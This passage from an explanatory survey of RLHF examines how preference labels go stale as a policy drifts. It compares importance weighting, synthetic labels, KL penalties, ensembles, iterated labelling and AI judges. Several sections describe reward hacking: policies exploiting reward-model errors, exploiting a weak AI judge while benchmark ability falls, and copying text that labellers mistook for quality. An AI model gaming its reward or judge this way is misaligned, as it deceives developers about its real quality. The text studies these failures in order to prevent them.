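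| D-REX | Demonstrations, noisy runs of the clone, and the reward | Nothing that affects the reward | Nothing |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Demonstrations, automatic labels and earlier labels | Clips for comparison | Label new clips throughout training |
| AIHF | Demonstrations and preference pairs | Answers to compare with the demonstrations | Nothing |
| LEOPARD | Demonstrations and earlier labels | Runs to rank below the demonstrations, and clips for comparison | Label new clips each round |
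| SPIN | Demonstrations | The losing answers | Nothing |
| DPO with a supervised loss | Demonstrations and preference pairs | Nothing | Nothing |

None of these methods updates the preference labels without people. AIHF and SPIN avoid new labels by assuming the demonstration is at least as good as anything the policy writes. This assumption helps when the policy has found an exploit, since its odd answers look nothing like the expert's, but it doesn't help choose between two new answers that differ from the demonstration in unfamiliar ways.

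The supervised loss needs no new samples, but it uses the least information about what the policy is doing. It raises the probability of the demonstrations, which lowers the total probability of other answers without identifying which of them are bad.

### When the policy overtakes the demonstrator

The assumption that the demonstration is better eventually becomes false if training succeeds. Suppose the demonstrator always writes 1 paragraph, and the policy has learned to write 2, which people prefer 73% of the time. SPIN would still label the demonstration as the winner, and LEOPARD would rank it higher. The labels are new and apply to the current policy's responses, but most people would disagree with them.

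Joint training has a milder form of the same problem. If the policy can write only 1 or 2 paragraphs, and the comparisons carry as much weight as the demonstrations, AIHF's formula averages the 73% from the comparisons with the 0% from the demonstrations, so the policy writes the better answer only 37% of the time. More comparisons would raise this figure, but the demonstrations would still pull it down.

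This problem occurred in practice in Enduro. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the loss that favoured the expert's actions, scores in Enduro improved, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell. A developer would therefore need to know when the policy has overtaken the demonstrator. In a game, the score can show this, but for an essay or a conversation, someone has to compare the policy's output with the demonstrator's. The experiments with AIHF and LEOPARD tell us little about what happens after the policy overtakes the demonstrator, because their demonstrations were good compared with the other data.

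Palan and colleagues offer one solution, an extension of DemPref called iterated correction. The person ranks the original demonstration against two new movements, and whichever ranks first serves as the demonstration in the next comparison. This helped most when the first demonstration was poor. In the moon-landing task, 10 comparisons with the extension then worked as well as about 20 without it, and in the driving task, 10 worked as well as far more than 25. The demonstration can improve along with the robot, but only because a person judges the new movements each time.

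## Can old preference labels be corrected without collecting new ones?

The old labels usually contain some evidence about the new policy, because the old policy occasionally wrote the kinds of answers that the new one writes often. A developer who can't collect more labels can give more weight to the old labels on those answers, much as ALICE does with demonstrations. Other methods estimate the missing labels, or leave the labels unchanged and limit how much harm the reward model's errors can do.

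### Deriving the weight

Importance weighting estimates the reward model's average loss on the current policy's pairs by multiplying the loss on each old pair by how much more often that pair would come up now:

average loss over new pairs = average of (weight × loss) over old pairs

For a labelled pair to come up, someone has to choose the prompt, the policy has to write both answers, and a human has to prefer w to l. The weight is the probability of all this under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the prompts and the human's tastes haven't changed, their probabilities cancel, which leaves

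weight = [π_new(w) / π_old(w)] × [π_new(l) / π_old(l)]

Both ratios can be calculated from the two models. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, the weighted reward model becomes as accurate on the current policy's pairs as a model of its type can be, so weighting removes the inconsistency that misspecification causes.

Suppose the old policy writes 0 paragraphs 49% of the time, 1 paragraph 49%, and 3 and 4 paragraphs 1% each. With unlimited unweighted labels, the best straight-line reward model has a slope of about 1.6, so it predicts that 4 paragraphs beat 3 in 83% of comparisons. The new policy writes 3 paragraphs half the time and 4 the other half. The ratio of new to old probability is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 for each of these lengths, so a pair of 3 and 4 gets a weight of 2,500. Pairs that include an answer of 0 or 1 paragraphs get a weight of zero. With these weights,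 the slope is −3 and the model correctly predicts that 4 beats 3 in 5% of comparisons.

A real dataset is less helpful. The old policy produces a pair with one 3-paragraph and one 4-paragraph response with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02%, so 10,000 old pairs contain about two such pairs, with a 14% chance of containing none. If there are exactly two, their labels have a 9% chance of contradicting each other. If both labels favour 3 paragraphs, the loss keeps falling as the slope gets steeper, so the fit is far too confident.

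Ackermann and colleagues' upper bound on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest weight and typically shrinks like 1/√n with n labels. If the largest weight is 2,500, the same guarantee therefore requires about 6 million (2,500²) times as many labels as it would with a largest weight of 1. Weights can be far larger for language models, because the ratios multiply across tokens. If the new policy makes every token of two 100-token answers 10% more likely, the pair's weight is about 190 million.

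### A staged correction

Ackermann and colleagues' method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), should in theory refit the reward model after every policy update. That would take too much computation, so OCRM works in stages of 100,000 training samples. After each stage, it reweights the old pairs, retrains the reward model on them, and continues training the policy. It also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy at the start of the stage, since the new reward model should be accurate near that policy, and resets the value function, the part of PPO that estimates how much reward to expect.

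In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of answers from the supervised model. The win rate is how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer. On a summarisation task with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate was 62.9% for ordinary PPO and 73.6% for three-stage OCRM, averaged over three runs with different starting models. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the pairs and judged the final answers, the win rate was 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for OCRM, in a single run. Retraining the reward model twice added 104 minutes to a run of just over nine hours.

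OCRM still did better than PPO when Ackermann and colleagues reduced the number of labels, but with few labels the offline methods did better than both. This limits OCRM's usefulness, since developers with few labels have the most reason to want to get more out of them.

### How much do the weights contribute?

Ackermann and colleagues also tested some of the changes separately, with one run for each version.

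| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL anchor moved | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the anchor while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points that OCRM gains over PPO. The remaining 4.2 points are hard to interpret because win rates in the main experiment varied by two or three points from run to run, and because OCRM adds both a reset and a newly trained reward model.

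The weights hardly differed from one another because OCRM raises each one to the power 0.001 to stop a few pairs from dominating. This turns a weight of 2,500 into 1.008. Long answers have more extreme weights, but even a pair that should count e^100 (about 10^43) times as much as another counts only 11% more. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that, for answers of 106 tokens, this is close to using the geometric mean of the token ratios. But that mean corresponds to a power of 1/106, or about 0.009, which is about nine times the power OCRM uses, so OCRM flattens the weights much more.

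Two-stage OCRM had win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% with powers from 0.001 to 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The win rates showed no clear trend as the weights were flattened less, although one might expect a consistent change if the weights mattered a lot. The experiments also lack a run with the same stages, resets and anchors in which every pair has a weight of 1. The language-model results are therefore good evidence for the whole procedure but weak evidence for importance weighting.

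The best evidence for the weights comes from the small task of picking points on a plane, where Ackermann and colleagues didn't flatten the weights. Each reweighted reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. But points on a plane are much easier to cover than texts, so the old data included more of what was needed for the later policies.

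The method also requires the probability the old policy assigned to each labelled answer. A developer who labelled their own model's answers can calculate this, but a public dataset often mixes answers from many models, and the probabilities aren't available for some of them.

### Reweighting direct training

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights each pair in the DPO loss by π_new(w) × π_new(l), the current policy's probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. It doesn't divide by the old policy's probabilities, so it doesn't need them. If pairs were sampled from the current policy and only those that already had a label were kept, likelier pairs would come up more often, so *WPO* counts them more.

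This reasoning leaves out how often each pair already appears in the dataset. Suppose the new policy writes answers of 0, 1, 3 and 4 paragraphs equally often. Pairs of 0 and 1 should count as much in total as pairs of 3 and 4, and importance weighting achieves this. WPO (weighted preference optimisation) gives both kinds of pair the same weight, so pairs of 0 and 1 count about 2,400 times as much in total because the old policy wrote more of them. Ackermann and colleagues show that WPO's weights are correct only if the old policy wrote all answers equally often, though they consider this a reasonable assumption when the old policy is unknown.

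Zhou and colleagues compute weights from the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so that long answers don't get tiny weights, and then adjust for the policy's overall confidence. They trained on 63,000 public preference pairs whose answers were written by other models. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% for a Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for a Llama 3 model.

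New answers made a bigger difference. Zhou and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, added one from GPT-4 Turbo and had GPT-4 Turbo judge them. Plain DPO trained on this data reached 37.9% and 44.2%. This comparison overstates the benefit of on-policy data, since the new data also included a strong model's answers and judgements. Still, they acknowledge that reweighting doesn't close the gap between old and on-policy data.

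Weighting pairs only by the probability of the losing answer worked about as well as the full method, while weighting them only by the probability of the winning answer usually did worse than DPO. This suggests that the most useful old labels are those on mistakes the policy would still make.

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that WPO changes how much each pair counts but keeps DPO's objective. WPO therefore doesn't determine what happens to answer C in the earlier example, where people compared only A and B. If the policy shifts most of its probability to C, the product of A's and B's probabilities falls by a factor of 64, so the only labelled pair has even less influence.

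### Guessing the missing labels

A developer can also sample new pairs from the current policy and have a program label them. *West-of-N* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which a preference model trained on the old labels picks the winner of each new pair, and a second reward model trains on the old and new pairs together. The training pairs then resemble what the policy writes, but the new labels reproduce the old model's predictions. The straight-line model with a slope of 1.6 would label 4 paragraphs as better than 3 every time, and training on these labels would make the slope steeper.

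*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) uses a different source of labels, the agreement among the policy's own answers. Its method, RLP-SPG, samples ten answers to each prompt and groups those that mean the same. If the largest group contains at least half the answers, its highest-scoring answer becomes the winner and an answer from another group becomes the loser. The reward model then trains on both the real and artificial labels, and policy training restarts from the supervised model.

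The artificial labels agreed with a simulated annotator 59% of the time, compared with 56% for labels from the old reward model and 50% for guessing. On 805 instructions, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2%. With human labels and human judges, it rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. Each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the gains are modest.

Agreement among samples is a sensible guide when a prompt has one right answer, since a model's mistakes tend to vary more than its correct answers. But Lang and colleagues found that prompts with no dominant group of answers tended to be open-ended or creative. The method discards these prompts, even though they are the ones for which human taste matters most. A policy that has drifted into a bad habit also repeats it across samples, so if seven of ten samples share an exploit, the method would label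 the exploit as the winner. The artificial winners were also longer than the losers, at 510 characters against 449, so the labels could strengthen an existing bias towards length.

Ackermann and colleagues compared these methods using the same gold model. The table shows win rates, with summarisation in the first four rows and a chatbot task in the last two.

| Model | DPO | WPO | PPO | RLP-SPG | OCRM, three stages |
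|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | – | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B (with GRPO instead of PPO) | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | – | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

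OCRM came first in every row, but it led by less than 2 points on the chatbot task. WPO beat DPO in only three of the six rows, although Ackermann and colleagues describe its improvement as consistent. RLP-SPG did worse than PPO in three of its four tests, but they wrote their own version because they found no public code. All rows except the first come from single runs.

### Making new answers look like old ones

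Domain adaptation transfers a model to a kind of data that has no labels, here by changing how the reward model represents answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains a reward model with two outputs. One learns to score answers from the labelled data. The other, a critic, measures how far apart the labelled and unlabelled texts are in the model's internal representation, and the model learns to make them indistinguishable to the critic. The idea is that whatever still predicts preferences after this should apply to both kinds of text.

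The method, DIAL, raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test pairs were in Korean, Thai or Chinese. It also raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3% when the labels were for formal writing and the test pairs were noisy internet posts. In these tests, the labelled and unlabelled data differ mainly in language or style, which gives a natural way to match them. None of the experiments used answers from a policy that was changing during training.

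Policy drift offers no such match. Suppose the labelled answers have 0 or 1 paragraphs and the new ones have 3 or 4, each equally often, and the labels favour 1 over 0. If the model represents 3 like 0 and 4 like 1, it will infer that 4 beats 3. If it represents 3 like 1 and 4 like 0, it will infer that 3 beats 4. Both matches make the old and new answers indistinguishable, so without labels on the new answers, the training objective doesn't favour the correct one. Making the answers look alike could also hide a real difference in quality between the old and new policies' answers.

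### Staying close to the labelled behaviour

If the labels can't be updated as the policy changes, training can keep the policy close to the behaviour they cover. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots. It scores the recorded segments of behaviour, gives each one a weight of exp(score/λ), and trains the policy to copy them in proportion to their weights. With λ = 1, a segment that scores 2 points higher counts 7.4 times as much. The method sets λ so that the reweighted segments stay within a chosen KL divergence of the original data.

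PAWS mainly addresses a different mismatch. A label on a 64-step segment only constrains the segment's total score, but most methods then train the policy on the learned score of each step. PAWS uses whole segments both to learn scores and to train the policy, which raised the success rate on ten robot-arm tasks to 78%, from 63–67% for versions that used single steps. It also prevents the policy from optimising scores on unrecorded behaviour, but this makes it depend on the old data for good examples.

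Taranovic and colleagues tested how selective the weights should be. With 500 comparisons, the policy did best when the weights concentrated on the equivalent of 10% of the data. With 50, it did best when the weights were spread over a much larger share, which kept the policy closer to the recorded behaviour. Developers should therefore trust high scores less when they have fewer labels.

The usual safeguard for language models is the KL penalty, which penalises distance from the old policy. Suppose a developer applies it while training against the straight line with a slope of 1.6, and the old policy rarely writes 3 or 4 paragraphs.

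| Penalty strength β | Answers with 4 paragraphs | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 1.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.76 |
| 2 | 13% | 1.86 |
| 1 | 59% | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.13 |

With the right penalty strength, the policy gains a little from the accurate part of the learned reward before the errors outweigh that gain. But even the best β in the table leaves the policy far short of the score of 3 it would earn by always writing 1 paragraph. The penalty discourages useful and harmful changes alike, so a β that blocks the 4-paragraph answers also blocks much of the improvement. The learned reward can't be used to choose the best β, because it rises every time the penalty gets weaker.

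In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the default penalty strength, β = 0.05, was too high for PPO. Lowering it to 0.03 raised the gold score, but tuning β never brought PPO up to OCRM's level. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that a penalty works much like early stopping. The penalty can prevent a collapse, but someone still has to choose how strong to make it.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

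A KL penalty restrains the policy by the same rule everywhere. To try to detect where the reward is unreliable, the developer can train an ensemble of reward models and compare their scores. If the scores for an answer differ widely, the labels probably don't determine its value. Pessimistic scoring then uses the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the spread, so the policy gains little from answers that only some of the models score highly.

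As before, the true reward 4x − x², the straight line 3x and the rising curve 2x + x² fit the labels equally well, because the labels only compare 0 with 1 paragraph. The table shows the scores each length would get from an ensemble of these three functions and from an ensemble of three straight lines with slopes of 2.8, 3 and 3.2.

| Paragraphs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied ensemble, average score | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
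| Varied ensemble, lowest score | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Straight lines, lowest score | 0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 11.2 |

Averaging doesn't help here because the average score is still highest at 4 paragraphs. Using the lowest score from the varied ensemble gives the right answer, 2, but only because one member happens to be correct. The straight lines all share the same error and give nearly the same score at 4 paragraphs, so pessimism barely lowers that score and the policy still moves to 4.

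The members of a real ensemble probably share some errors, since they usually train on the same labels and often start from the same language model. If the labellers favoured longer answers, every member can learn that preference. Ackermann and colleagues cite three 2024 papers in which training with ensembles produced better policies. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward. Averaging also helped in McKinney and colleagues' two-room task, where the networks probably made different errors.

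Pessimism is a disadvantage when the uncertain answers are good. Even if people did value each extra paragraph, the varied ensemble would still hold the policy at 2, because an ensemble can be used to identify answers whose value is uncertain but not which of them people would like.

### What the old labels can't supply

Some theories treat reward learning and policy learning as a single problem to account for how the reward will change the policy, but they still need labels. *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024), for example, requires the reward to fit preferences between the current policy's own outputs, which somebody has to provide. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) includes a version of its method that keeps collecting new samples during training and periodically retrains the reward model.

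New labels can be unavoidable because people with different tastes may label the old policy's answers in the same way. Suppose answers have at most 4 paragraphs, and one person values an answer of x paragraphs at 4x − x² while another values it at 3x. Both prefer 1 paragraph to none 95% of the time, so if the old policy never wrote more than 1, their labels don't distinguish them. Any method that relies only on these labels, the models' probabilities and unlabelled samples would train the same policy for both people. If that policy writes 4 paragraphs, the first person gets the worst possible answer and the second gets the best. Pretraining may make one set of tastes seem more plausible, but it doesn't reveal which person is using the assistant. Asking them to compare 3 paragraphs with 4 probably would, since the first person would choose 3 and the second would choose 4, each with 95% probability.

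## When are new labels needed, and which ones?

A developer needs new labels once the policy writes answers whose value can't be determined from the old labels. One comparison could be enough in the last example, but in a real system nobody knows in advance which comparison is missing, so developers usually repeat the whole process of labelling and training. They have to decide how often to repeat it and what to do with the labels they already have.

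### The labelling cycle

Each round goes like this:

1. The current policy answers a set of prompts, at least twice each.
2. People compare the answers.
3. The developer refits the reward model.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the new reward model, and the next round begins.

This is DAgger's loop with comparisons in place of corrections. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI ran it almost continuously, retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. Each time, they started from the original language model and trained on all the labels so far. They collected labels faster early on, and by the middle of the run they had three quarters of those they planned to collect during it.

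On a task of summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred this policy to one trained on the same number of labels on samples from the starting model. Its win rate is 64% in the results, though the introduction gives 71%. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a happy style or a vividly descriptive one, fresh labels made no difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this is because the style tasks require very little data.

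Even so, they recommended collecting labels in batches and leaving the reward model fixed in between, rather than labelling continuously. With continuous labelling, a bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and by the time their checks identified a careless labeller, the reward model had already trained on some of that person's labels.

Later projects kept collecting labels as their models changed. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used repeated rounds to get more labels on high-scoring answers, where the reward model was unreliable. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before training each version, the team collected labels on answers from the latest existing ones.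 For image tasks, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta updated the pool of models producing the answers every week.

Among more recent models, Meta's chatbot characters still depend on repeated batches of human labels, but some open models use far less human judgement. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) explains how their answers were labelled. For Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, a language model judged the answers. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's answer was better. This method needs no judge, but it doesn't show whether the new policy's own answers are any good.

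### What to keep from earlier rounds

Suppose the policy in the paragraph example has moved from writing 0 or 1 paragraphs to writing 3 or 4, and people have labelled pairs from both before and after the move. A reward model with a squared term can recover the true reward by fitting both sets of labels, though neither set is enough by itself. The policy can then learn to write 2 paragraphs, even though nobody has judged an answer of that length.

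Throwing away the old labels can even make the policy oscillate. A straight-line reward fitted only to the newest labels would have a slope of 3 in the first round and −3 in the second, so the policy would go from short answers to long ones and back, even though every label was correct and fresh.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the main options over four rounds. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and most of the reward models had 70 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions.

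After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round this no longer happened, even when the reward model was trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions. The first round used the same amount of data, so the improvement must have come from the source of the answers. Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked better still, but it used four times as much data. A sample of the pooled labels the size of a single round did only slightly better than the newest labels alone, so much of the benefit of pooling probably comes from having more labels.

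Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was the safest choice. When the policy simply continued from the previous round, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the reward model kept receiving fresh labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers losing variety after so much training. Starting from a blend of the policy's parameters before and after the last round gave steady improvement but couldn't correct the runs that had gone most wrong. Restarting from the supervised model, though safer, discards any useful training the policy has already had.

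The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. This result comes from small models and a simulated judge with fixed preferences, so three rounds isn't a general rule. A chatbot would also need new labels as it gained users and features.

### Reaching behaviour the first policy never showed

In robotics, a person may want something that the robot has never done, so no label on its first attempts can describe it. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, deal with this by moving in small steps. In each round, the robot makes a batch of attempts and the user picks out the better ones. The policy then trains in two modes, one on the preferred attempts and one on all successful attempts so far, and the method exaggerates the difference between them:

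new probability ∝ p(all) × [p(preferred) / p(all)]^w

If a certain height makes up 10% of all attempts but 20% of the preferred ones, the ratio is 2. With w = 5, the setting in the main experiments, that height gets 32 times its original weight before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. (The real method applies this idea inside the model that generates each movement, so the formula is only an approximation.)

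A robot arm had to learn to lift a cube higher while moving it onto a plate. Three rounds of 50 attempts raised the maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. Three more rounds added only 0.6 cm. In another test, five rounds of 30 attempts cut the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The robot still succeeded in over 90% of attempts in most rounds.

150 labelled attempts is a very small number, but height and speed are easy to judge, and in the simulations a program ranked the attempts by a measured score. People's opinions of an essay are much noisier, so a language model would need more labels to get a clear direction for its updates.

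### Noticing that the labels are out of date

The most direct check is to have people compare some of the current policy's answers and count how often the reward model agrees. With 200 freshly labelled pairs and an accuracy of 57%, the standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 200), or about 3.5 points. That is enough to notice a fall from 72% to 57%, like the one Meta saw between its September and October batches, but a fall from 72% to 69% would take about 950 pairs to detect at two standard errors. For *Llama 2*, Meta kept 1,000 examples from every batch for testing.

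Labels collected for evaluation can also be used for training. Ziegler and colleagues regularly collected comparisons between the starting model and the current policy to measure progress, then added them to the reward model's training data. Evaluation should come first, because a reward model will look too accurate on pairs it has already trained on.

A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the reward model has got worse. *Llama 2* reports how often its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators, broken down by how much better they thought the preferred answer was. The last two columns are invented to show what can happen as a model improves and its answers become more alike.

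| Annotator's rating of the preferred answer | Reward model's accuracy | Share of an early batch | Share of a later batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 20% | 30% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 20% | 40% |

Overall accuracy would fall from 67.6% to 61.7%, although the reward model is just as accurate as before on each kind of pair. Meta's annotators did rate more pairs as near-ties as the chat model improved. A developer can allow for this by asking annotators how strong each preference is and comparing accuracy on pairs with similar ratings. Mixing in some pairs from the old policy on the same prompts also helps. If accuracy drops on both policies' pairs, the annotators or the prompts have probably changed. If it drops only on the new policy's answers, policy drift is the likelier cause.

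The policy's KL divergence since the last batch of labels takes no extra work to track between checks. It measures how far the policy has moved but not whether the reward model is still accurate on the policy's current outputs, so it is better for deciding when to run a check than for replacing one.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Labels are expensive, so it makes sense to collect them where they could change the reward model. The three functions that fitted the old labels equally well, 4x − x², 3x and 2x + x², all predict that 1 paragraph beats none 95% of the time, so another label on that pair wouldn't help distinguish them. But they predict that 4 paragraphs beat 2 with probabilities of 2%, 99.8% and almost 100%, respectively. If all three functions seemed equally likely beforehand, a single label in favour of 2 paragraphs would raise the probability of the true function, 4x − x²,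 to more than 99%.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a selection method built on this principle at Google DeepMind. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in each pair people would choose. The method selects the pair on which the predictions differ most for labeling. For example, if the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, comparing "positive" with "neutral" is more useful than comparing "positive" with "positive sentiment".

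With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels of the starting model's answers. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving after a million labels, which is far beyond the range of their data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels and judged the final results, so the study doesn't show how much human labour the method would save. The tenfold saving also combines the effects of using fresh answers and choosing the pairs well.

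*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of pairs separately from the freshness of the answers. The study trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO and labelled the current policy's answers in every run, so only the choice of pairs differed. Its selection method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The method had no consistent advantage over picking pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that answers from the current policy are already so relevant that a random sample works well.

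Selection did help in one fragile case. With two of the judges, Gemma-2B models trained on random pairs lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks because some runs collapsed, while models trained on selected pairs lost almost nothing. The study tested only one selection method, which doesn't use disagreement between reward models, so it doesn't directly contradict Asghari and colleagues.

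Researchers also disagree about what makes a pair informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label on a pair where each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred contains about five times as much information about the difference in scores as a label on a pair where one answer has a 95% chance. Melikidze and colleagues instead choose pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and report results as good as those of standard methods with as little as one sixth of the labels. A language model judged the answers, which came from 30 different models, so the gaps were larger than a single policy would usually produce. A near-tie helps to measure a small difference precisely, but a policy may learn more from a clear example of what to do and what to avoid.

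*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Haytham M., 2026) uses disagreement among an ensemble of reward models to decide whether to buy a label. When the models agree about a pair, the ensemble supplies the label itself. This saves money on easy pairs, but it could hide a mistake the models share. The three straight lines with slopes of 2.8, 3 and 3.2 all give 4 paragraphs about a 95% chance of beating 3, so this rule would record the wrong label without asking anyone. Having people label some randomly chosen pairs would guard against this, whichever selection method the developer uses.

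### AI labellers

A language model can judge new answers within seconds. In online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, the current policy writes two answers, a language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair immediately. Direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) leaves out the reward model and uses the judge's score for each answer as the reward.

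Both methods remove the delay between writing an answer and judging it. But the judge is usually a fixed model, so, like a reward model, it may be unreliable on answers unlike its training data. Collecting more labels also doesn't average out its errors. For example, if an AI judge overrates every paragraph by 2 points, it scores an answer of x paragraphs as 6x − x². Fresh labels from this judge would stop the policy from writing 4 paragraphs, but the policy would settle on 3 instead of 2.

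When Oh and colleagues used a weak judge, a reward model based on the small language model DeBERTa, their policies often beat the starting model in over 90% of the judge's comparisons while accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10%. The trade-off was milder with stronger judges. Exploitation of the judge isn't inevitable, since the one Agnihotri and Kapoor used for mathematics stayed reliable throughout a short run.

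A test with the same judge can't reveal this problem, since a policy that has learned to exploit the judge will pass. In one experiment, Oh and colleagues used GPT-5 models both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the result. It would be safer to let the AI label most pairs and have people label a random 200 from time to time. If the AI's agreement with people drops sharply, its labels are no longer a good substitute for human labels.

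Demonstrations can supply automatic labels too. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) measures how far each of a robot's new attempts progresses along a few expert demonstrations, and labels the parts that progress further as preferred. This keeps the comparisons up to date without human labels, but a better way of doing the task could score badly if it looks unlike the demonstrations.

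### What fresh human labels can't fix

People can only compare what the policy writes. If it writes 4 paragraphs 99% of the time and 3 paragraphs otherwise, only about 20 of 1,000 random pairs will contain both lengths, and we can't learn which length is better from the rest. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety in this way, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that ordinary online sampling explores only through the policy's own randomness. Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from several snapshots of their model at once, and *Llama 2* describes taking the two answers to each prompt from different versions of the model.

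Rho and colleagues measured how much the initial variety matters. They trained one robot policy on demonstrations that carried a bowl at heights between 12.5 and 17.5 cm and another on heights between 14 and 16 cm. After preference training, the policy trained on the wider range reached about 24 cm and succeeded in over 85% of attempts, while the other reached about 20 cm and succeeded in roughly half.

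The cycle also corrects overrated answers much better than underrated ones. As in the Atari games, people get to see and mark down whatever the reward model overrates, because the policy does more of it. But the policy mostly stops giving answers that the reward model underrates. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good and equally common at first, but the reward model scores one of them 6 points too low. After training with a KL penalty of β = 1, only about 5 in 1,000 pairs would include both kinds. With β = 0.5, it would be about one pair in 80,000, so people would hardly ever get the chance to correct the mistake.

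A model can also lose skills when it is trained only on recent answers. Through the third version, Meta trained each *Llama 2* chat model only on the best answers from the version before, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem. Even with a steady supply of new labels, training can become unstable. When Asghari and colleagues tried earlier online methods, performance rose and then collapsed. They prevented the collapse by adding a small constant to every reward signal, which makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat whatever it has written.

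Finally, the labellers may be wrong. In their summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training, and the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the original text. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the policy's summary. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but the researchers concluded that some labellers were probably using it as a quick test of accuracy, rather than judging by the standard the model was meant to learn. When choosing the best of four summaries, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time.

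More labels from the same people would have taught the policy to copy even more reliably. Better instructions can help with summaries, but some answers, such as a long proof or a large program, may be too difficult for most people to compare. Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI could explain why it thinks one answer is better, so that a person only has to check the explanation. This would make the person's job easier if wrong explanations are easier to spot than wrong answers.
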